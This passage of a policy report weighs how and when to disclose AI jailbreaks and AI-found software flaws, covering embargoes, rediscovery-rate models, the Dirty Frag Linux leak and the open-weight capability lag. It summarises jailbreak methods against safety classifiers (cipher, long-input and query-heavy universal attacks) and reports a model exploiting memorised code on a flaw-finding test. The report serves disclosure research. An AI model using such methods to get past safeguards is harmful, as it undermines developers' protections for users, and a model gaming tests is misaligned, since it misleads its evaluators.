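Only the first case resembles the 90-day disclosure routine for software flaws. Three of the six statements give no dates, so an outsider can't tell how long the developer had. Much of the fourth column also describes something less than a fix. For *No, of Course I Can!*, each company stated that it understood the flaw and permitted publication, which doesn't show that it had repaired the flaw.

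In two of the three historical cases, the flaw returned or was never fully fixed. The training-data problem returned in 2025 through other methods. Ten months after Anthropic published its work on long inputs, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* still listed very long prompts among the ways people jailbreak models, which suggests that the fix had not removed the general weakness. The response to the attack by Carlini and colleagues was the most like a software fix, since OpenAI and Google changed the interface through which customers reach the model. None of the later work discussed here revives that attack, though the change was meant only to make it more difficult or more expensive.

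UK AISI published before either company had finished. The institute argued that its method did not exploit a single flaw that a company could patch, and that defenders elsewhere needed to know about it. Instead of waiting, it withheld details, and tested whether that would work by watching experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. It concluded that the engineers would need to do substantial further research. A researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help.

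This is better evidence than most papers offer for their redactions, but it measures how hard the missing details are to replace and is little evidence of how well the fixes work. A well-funded group could also spend several weeks replacing those details without much difficulty. The attack took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer who triggered so many warnings would probably lose the account long before succeeding, which adds some protection. The institute has set no date for releasing the rest, so by the definitions used earlier, it delayed the general method, and its redaction of the working copy counts as permanent for now.

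These six cases are not a representative sample of jailbreak research, because the finders in all of them chose to warn somebody. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, told no developer before publication because its jailbreaks used types of framing that were already widely known. It withheld the exact prompts but offers them to researchers on request. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks, found that some papers release their code openly and others observe an embargo, and declined to say which was right.

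### Fixing one jailbreak and fixing a whole class

People who work on jailbreaks disagree about whether developers can fix them. Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, 2026). They quote Google as saying that it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in its report *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that all models are vulnerable in principle, though good defences can make jailbreaks very difficult.

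All three can be right, because "jailbreak" can mean an instance or a class. An instance is one prompt, or one recipe for making prompts, and a developer can often stop it within days or weeks. A class is every prompt that exploits the same underlying weakness. Google's remark makes most sense as a claim about classes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute it even for classes, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class after seeing a few examples.

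The evidence on classes is mixed. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his team at UK AISI had broken one model in about 10 minutes with a public attack and needed over seven hours for another released six months later. In January 2026, nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's new classifiers in 1,700 hours of attempts. Then attackers improved too. According to Hayum, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, and one for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours, which took a few days to extend to longer tasks.

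It is hard to tell whether a whole class of jailbreaks has been fixed, as the case of ciphers shows. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that its improved classifiers could recognise disguised harmful requests whatever the encoding. A year later *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported a cipher jailbreak of commercial models, including Anthropic's. Both claims may be true, because developers put their best classifiers on a few subjects, such as biological weapons. Davies found that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A developer and a researcher could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a class had been fixed, if they had different subjects in mind.

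Software also has classes of flaw, but programmers can sometimes rule out a whole class at once. A website that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command is open to a whole family of attacks, which a programmer can block one at a time or prevent entirely by writing the command differently. Nobody has an equivalent of the second option for language models. Hayum's explanation is that a model learns from examples where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, and that no set of examples will place the line correctly everywhere. Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in use.

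The analogy with software therefore holds for a single prompt but not for a class of jailbreaks, and a paper usually publishes something in between. If the developer has blocked one prompt and the paper explains the method behind it, readers can make new prompts that the block doesn't cover. But if the researcher waits until the whole class is fixed, she may never publish. A more practical release condition would require a set amount of testing. For example, she could publish once independent testers who know the method have spent 40 hours trying to revive it and failed. None of the six statements reports such a test.

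Such a test needs prompts that the developer hasn't seen. Transluce keeps some back for this reason, and the industry consortium MLCommons recommends a similar approach in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). Under its rules, developers should learn in general terms how a safeguard failed, while the test prompts stay protected so that nobody can tune a model to pass them. But a developer with only a general description may take longer to reproduce the failure, and users remain exposed in the meantime.

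### Waiting for a successor model

Delaying publication until the developer has replaced the affected model works best when no other model has the flaw. This seemed true of the attack on ChatGPT, because Nasr and colleagues said it was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo and didn't work on any other commercial model they had tested.

But more than one company can host the same model. After the paper appeared, a writer for The Decoder, a technology news site, tried the request on Microsoft's Azure version of gpt-3.5-turbo. It repeated the word and then produced random text, while OpenAI's own service leaked nothing. He couldn't confirm that the text came from the training data, so the test is weak evidence of a leak. It is better evidence that one company's fix may not reach every copy of a model, and that the patch gap for hosted models is small only where the developer controls every copy.

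A newer model can also be easier to break than an older one. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* found that GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to its jailbreak, while the earlier GPT-5.2 resisted it. If a researcher had found a weak form of this jailbreak in an older model and promised to publish it when the next version arrived, she would have released the method just as it became more useful.

Davies's results explain why newer models aren't reliably safer. He found that models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). The large improvements in resistance came from companies that had invested in safeguards. A more capable successor is therefore a good reason to publish only if the developer has also used the time to build better defences.

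In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) reported that their automated attack succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and only rarely on Claude 2. They warned that this apparent progress against such attacks might be misleading, because they had developed the prompts on an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers, which probably made GPT-3.5 an unusually easy target.

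A safeguard may also stay in use after a model it protects is retired. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's classifiers, it attacked them through Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was faster and cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5 and had the same classifiers. Anyone with the attack and access to Opus could still have used it after Sonnet was retired. A researcher who wants to hold back this sort of jailbreak until a replacement arrives should therefore wait for a new safeguard, even if the model is retired first.

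Waiting can make a jailbreak less dangerous even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that compares what the model gives an attacker with what other tools already offer. In its example, a jailbreak that makes a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This drop in danger applies only to the answers the old model can give. If the method still works on the model's successor, waiting has made publication more dangerous, because the method now unlocks a more capable model.

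A cautious version of the successor condition would therefore require that every service has stopped running the old model and that someone has tried the method on its replacement and failed. A finder with an account can check the second requirement herself. The first depends on companies that may have customers who don't want to switch, so she would also need a deadline.

### Jailbreaks that work on several developers' models

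Many jailbreaks transfer, meaning that a prompt made for one model also works on another. Zou and colleagues developed prompts on open models, then tried all of them in turn on commercial models for each of 388 harmful requests. They succeeded with 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5 and nearly 50% on GPT-4 and the first Claude. These results are from 2023 models and are weak evidence of how today's would fare, but they show that models from different companies can have the same weakness even if the companies share no code or staff.

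An embargo agreed with one developer doesn't suit a jailbreak that works on models from three. Suppose the first developer fixes it on day 10, the second on day 40, and the third never does. If the researcher publishes on day 10, she gives attackers a working method against the other two developers' models. If she waits for all three fixes without setting a deadline, she never publishes. Telling all three developers on day 0 at least gives them the same head start, though each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

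Several teams have already told a wider group of companies about their attacks. Carlini and colleagues notified popular services that were not vulnerable to their attack, in case a variation worked. Anthropic briefed its competitors about an attack that uses long inputs before publishing it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* suggests contacting developers first when an attack transfers to their hosted models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation notify every affected company at once, under a limited embargo. At present, the confidentiality terms of a company's reward scheme may prevent a participant who finds a jailbreak from telling anyone else.

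A researcher who finds a jailbreak may struggle to find someone to tell. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Where policies dealt with particular kinds of flaw, they accepted reports of model theft 90% of the time and reports of jailbreaks 27% of the time. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary software problems. An industry-wide embargo would have to include companies whose policies exclude jailbreaks, and it could never cover people who run their own copies of an open-weight model.

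### What publication adds to a private report

A private report can give the developer everything it needs to fix the flaw, so the case for publication rests on its benefits to everyone else. One benefit is that it reaches developers the finder didn't know about. *No, of Course I Can!* was published partly to forewarn other companies that let customers train their models. UK AISI thought its findings mattered to anyone who protects an AI system with a classifier, because its main advice was to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

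The institute could have given that advice without describing the attack, but readers would then have had to take its word that judging requests one at a time wasn't enough. Companies might reasonably have hesitated to pay for a new monitoring system without more evidence. Publishing the general method gave readers a reason to believe the claim. It is harder to say whether that required as much detail as the paper contained.

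Publication also lets outsiders check a fix. Reporters at 404 Media and The Decoder could test OpenAI's repair only because they knew what request to type, and one of them found odd behaviour on a second company's service. If the flaw had been reported privately, the public would have had only OpenAI's word that it was fixed. MLCommons proposes letting authorised auditors inspect attack materials in a secure store. That would allow an independent check without releasing the attack to the public, although it would exclude reporters.

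Private findings don't accumulate as published ones do. The 2026 cipher paper describes what its researchers believed was the first cipher jailbreak of commercial models, although a year earlier Anthropic had mentioned cipher attacks by government testers. The researchers may have meant a narrower kind of attack, or a few lines in a company announcement may have been too little for others to build on.

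Some research on jailbreaks can proceed without public access to a working attack. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, used UK AISI's attack to study whether jailbreaking makes a model less capable. They obtained their most substantial jailbreaks through partnerships with the institute and its American counterpart. This supports sharing details privately with researchers, though those without such partnerships would have to develop the jailbreaks again themselves.

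A private report can also fail. In May 2026 a researcher named Green told AI companies about a flaw that let outsiders reuse the hidden reasoning of their models, and said afterwards that the companies had not acknowledged any security implications. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) extended this work and found 182 passwords and other credentials in reasoning that people had posted online. The companies acknowledged this report, and the same attacks stopped working before publication. The evidence of harm, the approaching publication, or both may have persuaded them. The cipher researchers had less success with Anthropic. They wrote to its safety address in April and again in May, then contacted individual employees, one of whom replied.

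These gains have to be weighed against the help that publication gives attackers, which nobody in these cases has measured. UK AISI thought that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring similar ideas already and that the added risk was small. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives publication more weight. It scores a jailbreak partly on how easily an attacker could obtain it, from zero for a confidential technique that takes months of specialist work to full marks for a public one. On that scale, a paper can immediately raise a jailbreak's severity without any change to the model. In practice, the increase would depend on how much of the method the paper left out and how many attackers had the patience to work out the rest.

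## How long a withheld detail stays secret

An embargo protects people only until attackers learn the detail, and the finder seldom hears when they do. A student who knows which buttons get a free lemonade from a vending machine could lose her secret in several ways. Another student could discover the buttons, a friend could tell someone, or somebody could compare a repaired circuit board with the old one. Even announcing that some machines give away lemonade, without saying how, could lead many other students to try the buttons.

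Telling fewer people reduces the risk of a leak. If each of 50 people has one chance in 1,000 of letting the detail out, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. Overwork probably makes each slip more likely. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on the oss-security mailing list, that the flood of reports to his open-source projects was causing more accidents that broke embargoes before everyone was ready.

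Stanley also worried that embargoed flaws could now leak through chatbots. Maintainers ask chatbots for help with these flaws, and the chatbot's operator may train its next model on what they type. Colleagues told him that new data takes about six months to reach a model, by which time his projects' 90-day embargoes would be over. Dahlman thought coding assistants were probably the bigger risk, since some can read a developer's files without asking.

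### A model with a single rate

The simplest way to estimate the risk of rediscovery is to assume that other people find the flaw at a constant rate of λ per day. The chance that it stays secret for *t* days is then e^(−λ*t*). Under this assumption, a flaw that has stayed hidden for a year is as likely to stay hidden for another day as one that has been hidden for a week.

Suppose other people rediscover half of all flaws within 90 days, and any flaw that is still secret has the same chance of being rediscovered each day. The chance that a flaw stays secret for 30 days is then the cube root of the chance that it stays secret for 90, or about 79%, so other people rediscover about 21% of flaws in the first month.

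The best-known estimate of the real rate is much lower. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study from the American think tank RAND, examined 207 exploits that a private research group had gathered between 2002 and 2016, along with the flaws they relied on. It reported that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year, which is about 1.4% in 90 days at a constant rate.

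The table gives the chance that somebody else has found the flaw by a given day.

| Rate of rediscovery | Day 14 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% in a year (RAND, 2017) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| A third in 90 days | 6% | 13% | 33% |
| Half in 90 days | 10% | 21% | 50% |
| One new finder every four days | 97% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

At RAND's rate, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk of rediscovery by less than one percentage point, so the finder can choose between the two deadlines on other grounds. If other people rediscover half of all flaws within 90 days, the same cut lowers the risk by 29 percentage points. In the case shown in the last row, even a two-week embargo is nearly useless.

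RAND's data don't fit a constant rate very well. Ablon reported that outsiders found 0.87% of the flaws over 90 days and 40% over 14 years, while a constant rate predicts 1.4% and 56%. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. RAND took the median over many intervals, and the group kept adding flaws during each interval, so outsiders had less time to find the ones added late. Ablon also estimated that a flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public, which at a constant rate would mean about 3.5% in 90 days. All three 90-day figures are small, though the largest is four times the smallest.

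The more serious gap is that RAND could count only the rediscoveries that somebody made public, which Ablon acknowledged, according to CyberScoop's *Zero-day study*. In The Intercept (2017), Columbia University's Healey objected that critics of government stockpiles worry about criminals and other states finding the same flaws and not disclosing them. RAND's figure is therefore best read as a minimum for its own period, before language models could search code.

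Assuming the same constant rate for every flaw also hides differences between flaws. Half of all flaws might be easy, with outsiders rediscovering each one at a rate of 0.1 a day, while nobody ever rediscovers the other half. Outsiders would still rediscover half of all flaws within 90 days, but they would rediscover about 48% within the first 30, instead of the 21% expected if every flaw had the same rate. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would then prevent almost no rediscoveries. To choose a deadline, a finder needs to know when rediscoveries happen as well as how many there are.

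Searches for the same flaw are also not independent, because when a company releases a better model, thousands of people may use it to search the same popular programs in the same week. A flaw could stay hidden for ten years, and then several people could find it in one afternoon.

### When one more day is worth waiting

Many people who rediscover a flaw will report it rather than use it in an attack. If one in ten rediscoverers is hostile and other people rediscover half of all flaws within 90 days, the chance that a hostile person has found a given flaw by then is about 7%. The original finder has to weigh that risk against the benefits of publishing.

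The following rule is an original illustration and comes from no policy or paper. Waiting one more day is worthwhile while

*N* × (*p* − *s*) > *V*

where *N* is the number of people still unprotected, *p* is each person's chance of being attacked that day if the detail is public, and *s* is the same chance if it is still secret. *V* is the daily value of public knowledge, measured in attacks prevented. Warned users might switch off the faulty feature, for example, or another developer might find the same weakness in its own product.

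If a flaw leaves a million people unprotected and publication would lead to 100 attacks a day, *p* is one in 10,000. If public knowledge would also prevent 20 attacks a day, the finder should wait while no attacker has the detail, because *s* is zero and waiting prevents 100 attacks a day. Once 800,000 people have installed a fix, waiting prevents only 20 attacks a day, the same number as public knowledge would, so she may as well publish.

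Now suppose nobody has installed anything, but attackers have gradually found the flaw and are already carrying out 80 attacks a day. Waiting would again prevent only 20 attacks, so secrecy is no longer justified, even though all million people are still unprotected. As rediscovery continues, *s* approaches *p*, the bracket approaches zero, and the size of *N* stops mattering.

This rule depends on how many of the possible attacks are already happening, not on whether any attacker knows the flaw. A spy agency that uses the flaw against a dozen diplomats barely changes *s*, but a criminal who sells a ready-made tool to thousands of customers can raise *s* almost to *p* within days. The table above gives only the chance of at least one rediscovery, so a finder can't use it alone to decide when to publish.

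### How Dirty Frag became public

The most widely cited failure of an embargo in 2026 involved two sets of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The first, Copy Fail, lets anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the Xint Code team found it with a one-hour AI scan and published it in late April, and Iranian attackers were using it within days.

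Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a similar problem, Dirty Frag, on 30 April, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. He and the Linux distributions agreed to withhold the details until 12 May, but a stranger published an exploit on 7 May, within hours of the agreement. Kim released his own write-up and exploit the same day at the maintainers' request. By 8 May, Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had released patches and workarounds, while several other distributions were still preparing theirs. Microsoft saw attackers using the flaws within 24 hours.

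The Decoder reported that outsiders had discovered the flaw independently, but one of them gave a different explanation on the day. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) wrote that he had built his exploit from the kernel's own fix, which was already in a public code repository. Another developer, Brad Spengler, had publicly remarked that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. SiCk read the code, recognised the weakness and published. He said he did not know about the embargo, and told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*) that he had not used AI to find the flaw.

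By SiCk's account, his own exploit came from neither a leak nor a blind rediscovery, though others may have been circulating. Dirty Frag fell into what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap", the period when a component's developers have a fix but the products built on it do not. The embargo kept Kim's write-up private after the kernel's developers had already published a fix that revealed part of the flaw. The case is strong evidence that an embargo is fragile once a fix is public, but it offers little evidence of how often language models lead people working independently to the same flaw.

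The breach also exposed more than SiCk had found. Dirty Frag combines two flaws, and his exploit used one. Kim's release covered both, and iTnews reported some days later that only one had a fix. But the release listed the parts of the kernel that administrators could switch off in the meantime, though doing so would disable some encrypted network traffic and a file-sharing system. In terms of the rule above, an early exploit had raised *s*, and the workaround gave *V* a real value.

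### Counts and anecdotes from 2026

According to The Decoder, Cloudflare security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in April that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying. He learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, or about one new finder every four days, as in the last row of the table. Anand asked how many others had found the flaw and not reported it.

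His question is a good one, but this is a single, memorable flaw. People write about being the eleventh to report a flaw, and seldom about reporting one that nobody else did. Many people would also look for a way to get free goods from a shop.

In the other story, Anand turned the published patch for React, a common tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. The exploit could only make a site unavailable, and Anand has more than a decade of experience. This one timed attempt shows that half an hour can be enough, but not what is typical. Project Zero treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, but that is a planning assumption rather than a second measurement.

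Google's reward programme covers far more flaws, and it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The number of duplicates depends partly on the total number of reports, so this rise doesn't show that any given flaw is 15 times as likely to be found again. If reports are spread at random over a large, fixed stock of flaws, doubling the reports roughly quadruples the duplicates. About four times as many reports would then produce 15 times as many duplicates, and the rate of rediscovery for each flaw would have risen about fourfold. Google's announcement gave no total for reports, so outsiders can't check whether this explains the rise.

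Maintainers' accounts are more relevant to a finder. In the oss-security thread, Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the embargoes ended. Greg KH, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers report the same AI-found flaws, often on the same day (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes the passage).

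The nearest thing to a rediscovery rate is an estimate by Douglas Bagnall of Samba, a file-sharing program, that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws receive more than one report. If all the duplicates arrived within 90 days, Samba would match the second row of the table, and a 30-day embargo would carry a 13% risk of rediscovery. But Bagnall didn't give a period, and he was giving an impression rather than a count. His estimate also leaves out anyone who found a flaw and didn't report it.

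Duplicate reports can also make the risk of an embargo failing look larger than it is. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained that people were reporting flaws the team had fixed a week or a month before. Those reports came after the flaws were public, so they don't show that an embargo would have failed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page likewise states that a significant part of incoming reports concern flaws that already have a fix.

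One participant doubted this pattern. ROI AI, a company that uses language models to find software flaws, had reported about a dozen to the cloud software project OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If each flaw independently had a one-in-three chance of attracting a duplicate report, there would be less than a 1% chance that none of a dozen did. But overloaded maintainers may not tell people that their reports are duplicates, and the rate of duplicates surely differs between projects.

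This evidence suggests that RAND's 1.4% is now far too low for flaws that a language model finds easily, but it doesn't establish a new figure. To measure one, a large software project could take every valid flaw reported in a single year, record when each report arrived, and count how many flaws had a second independent report before the fix became public. This count would still miss people who found a flaw but didn't report it. The project could estimate their number only by assuming a ratio of attackers searching for flaws to honest reporters.

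### Whether AI-found flaws are already public

Maintainers have to choose an embargo policy without knowing how long a flaw will stay secret. On the oss-security list, Jacob Bachmeyer argued for abandoning embargoes on flaws that a language model finds. He reasoned that anyone who asks a similar model a similar question should get a similar answer, so maintainers should treat the flaw as already public. One hostile user who finds it is enough to start attacks, and that user won't report it. Embargoes also take work, and if that work delays the fix, users stay exposed for longer.

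Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier and now wrote that they "play against security". He disagreed that only a powerful model could find the same flaws, arguing that a determined person could find them by running a small model several times and guiding its search. He had begun merging fixes immediately and leaving unneeded details out of the accompanying notes.

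In a message quoted by Santiago Ruano Rincón, Yves-Alexis Perez objected that leaving those details out also hides important fixes from the people who package and install the software. The Dirty Frag flaw supports his objection, because SiCk recognised it from the code. Attackers have a strong reason to read every change closely, while busy administrators may rely on the note to decide which updates are urgent.

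Other replies defended secrecy. One of Stanley's colleagues pointed out that the public models are slow and expensive. Calling every flaw they find trivial to find again, the colleague argued, is like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw, which was true before language models too. Bagnall argued that language models make it easier for attackers with little skill to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time, and coordination helps with that.

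ROI AI argued that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It said it would not have reported one serious OpenStack flaw if it had known the project would make the report public. It also said it was using language models to collect security details that careless engineers reveal in bug reports and code reviews. Bachmeyer suspected he was arguing with a machine promoting a product. Whether a person or a machine wrote the message, the practice it describes is easy to copy, and a project that handles flaws in public should expect attackers to read what it posts.

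Stanley noted that publishing a report immediately would let the whole community help with the repair and let developers use the chatbots many of them now depend on. He nevertheless settled for something more modest, and kept reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

Torvalds proposed that any security flaw found by AI should be public, and Tarreau (2026), replying in *Documentation*, agreed that this would help the Linux kernel's security team a lot. Tom's Hardware reported that Torvalds later called such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret". The Linux 7.1 documentation now includes an instruction to treat AI-assisted reports as public, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

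The phrase "already public" conflates two claims. The evidence supports the claim that somebody else may well have the flaw, but not that everyone who would use a published report has it. An embargo still holds back those who don't. Bachmeyer's case is therefore strongest when working in public makes the repair much faster. Suppose a repair takes 14 days under embargo and seven in public, and users are safe as soon as it is done. The public repair then leads to fewer attacks in total only if the attack rate under embargo, from attackers who found the flaw themselves, is more than half the rate after publication.

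A rule based on how someone found a flaw is easy to apply, which matters to a team with hundreds of reports to sort. But it is a crude guide to how long a detail will stay secret, because it doesn't account for Dahlman's distinction between searches that take few resources and those that take many. It also depends on reporters admitting that they used AI, and those who prefer an embargo have a reason not to.

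### What an announcement gives away

Bostrom's attention hazard can be large. Suppose an attacker's tool can check 200 files a day, and only one of a program's 100,000 files contains the flaw. The attacker will need 250 days on average to find it. If the announcement names the 1,000-file component that contains the flaw, the average falls to 2.5 days.

Naming a famous product reveals much less, because attackers are already searching it for flaws. According to SecurityWeek, Project Zero expected no effect on attacks when it began naming the affected product within a week of each report. That expectation seems reasonable for a program like Windows, but it is less convincing for a small library that nobody had thought worth attacking.

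In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and described several of them. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network. Another had been in OpenBSD, a related system, for 27 years. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security system, then tested small, cheap models, most open-weight, on some of these flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

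AISLE had given the models a lot of help. Its researchers picked out the one faulty function, explained what it did and asked whether it was secure. On the OpenBSD flaw, which is subtler, only one of the eight models recovered the full chain of reasoning, and another classified the code as secure. The test didn't cover building a working exploit, though several models produced plausible approaches when AISLE described the obstacles. Fort says the experiments don't show that small models can find and exploit such flaws on their own.

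A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had repaired the function. AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. If one function in 1,000 were faulty and the tool did as badly on the rest, an attacker would get about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. The tool would probably do better on ordinary code, since a repaired function looks very similar to the broken one. Even so, a reliable announcement that a particular function has a serious flaw would save the attacker most of the work of checking false alarms.

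Fort concludes instead that a good system can scan everything with cheap models and filter the results afterwards. If he is right, the hint in an announcement helps attackers who have only the models more than it helps those with such a system, who would have searched there anyway. AISLE has a commercial interest in claiming that the system matters more than the model, although it published the full transcripts for others to check.

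In a later post, AISLE wrote that it and Anthropic were each publicly credited with three flaws in one FreeBSD release cycle. Equal totals don't show that either company rediscovered the other's flaws. If all six were different, that would suggest FreeBSD has so many flaws that two capable teams can search it without finding the same ones.

AISLE's test shows that small models can often recognise a simple flaw once someone has pointed them to it. A bare announcement gives less guidance than that. To measure how much it helps, researchers would have to give people the announcement and the whole program, and time how long they take to find the flaw. UK AISI did something similar when it watched engineers try to rebuild its jailbreak from the public paper. A second group, searching the same program without the announcement, would show how much time the announcement saved.

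## How soon open-weight models can do the same

An open-weight model more capable than those AISLE tested may be able to find a faulty function without anyone pointing to it. If so, an embargo on the flaw loses most of its purpose. Suppose the student found the button sequence for free lemonade with a robot that tries every sequence overnight, and only a few people own such a robot. Once the shops give the robot away, anyone who wants free lemonade can have the sequence by morning, whether or not she publishes it.

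The capability lag is the time between a capability first appearing in any model and first appearing in an open-weight model. It sets a rough limit on how long a finder can usefully withhold a discovery made with a new model. The lag may start well before she uses the capability. If the lag is four months and she finds a flaw three months after the new model came out, she has about a month left before anyone can search for it with an open-weight model, which nobody can monitor or withdraw.

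Secrecy can end sooner if someone rediscovers the detail, or last a little longer if attackers are slow to adopt the open model or don't think to search that program. In the rule for waiting one more day, the open model's arrival raises *s*, the chance of an attack while the detail is still secret, but doesn't immediately raise it to *p*. The lag also matters for some jailbreaks, because an attacker has less use for a method of extracting help from a hosted model if an open-weight model gives the same help.

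### How testers estimate the lag

Testers usually give the same tasks to open and closed models, find the closed model whose score is nearest to the open one's, and count the months between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, applied this method to 70 short exercises in skills such as finding flaws and breaking codes, and to a set of simulated networks. The exercises ranged from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to ones that required more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each exercise. One of the networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts at it.

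The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines the results of many tests into one scale. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released in June. CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

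CAISI assessed the next version, GLM-5.3, in September. It estimated from its combined cyber tests that the model was about four months behind the best American systems (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
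| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | The American frontier | About 4 months |

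UK AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range describes the leading open model, so it excludes DeepSeek's worse result on the simulated network. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, put the overall lag at about four months.

Open models' lag in months can shrink even as they fall further behind in ability. If the best closed models improve steadily by *r* points a month and the best open model is *G* points behind, the lag is *G*/*r* months. An open model that is 120 points behind when the best closed models are gaining 20 points a month has a lag of six months. If the closed models then speed up to 40 points a month and the gap widens to 160, the lag falls to four months. Someone withholding a detail needs to know the lag, because that is how long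 she has before open models catch up with the model she used.

### Why the estimates differ

The lag depends partly on the task. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on UK AISI's short exercises and nearly seven on the simulated network, where it stalled after step 11 on average. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than exercises. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. A finder withholding a single software flaw should probably plan around the four-month figure, since finding one flaw is more like a short exercise.

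The estimated lag also depends on the subject. CAISI's two estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by two months, one covering only cyber tasks and the other also covering mathematics, science and software engineering. UK AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so the four-month figure can't be used to estimate the lag in biology.

A model can also score higher on public tests than on private ones if its developer trained it on the public questions, by accident or on purpose. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI gave it a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

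Memory can distort a test of flaw-finding in another way. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, but this doesn't help it find real flaws that were there from the start. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it isn't clear whether the effect makes the measured lag too short or too long.

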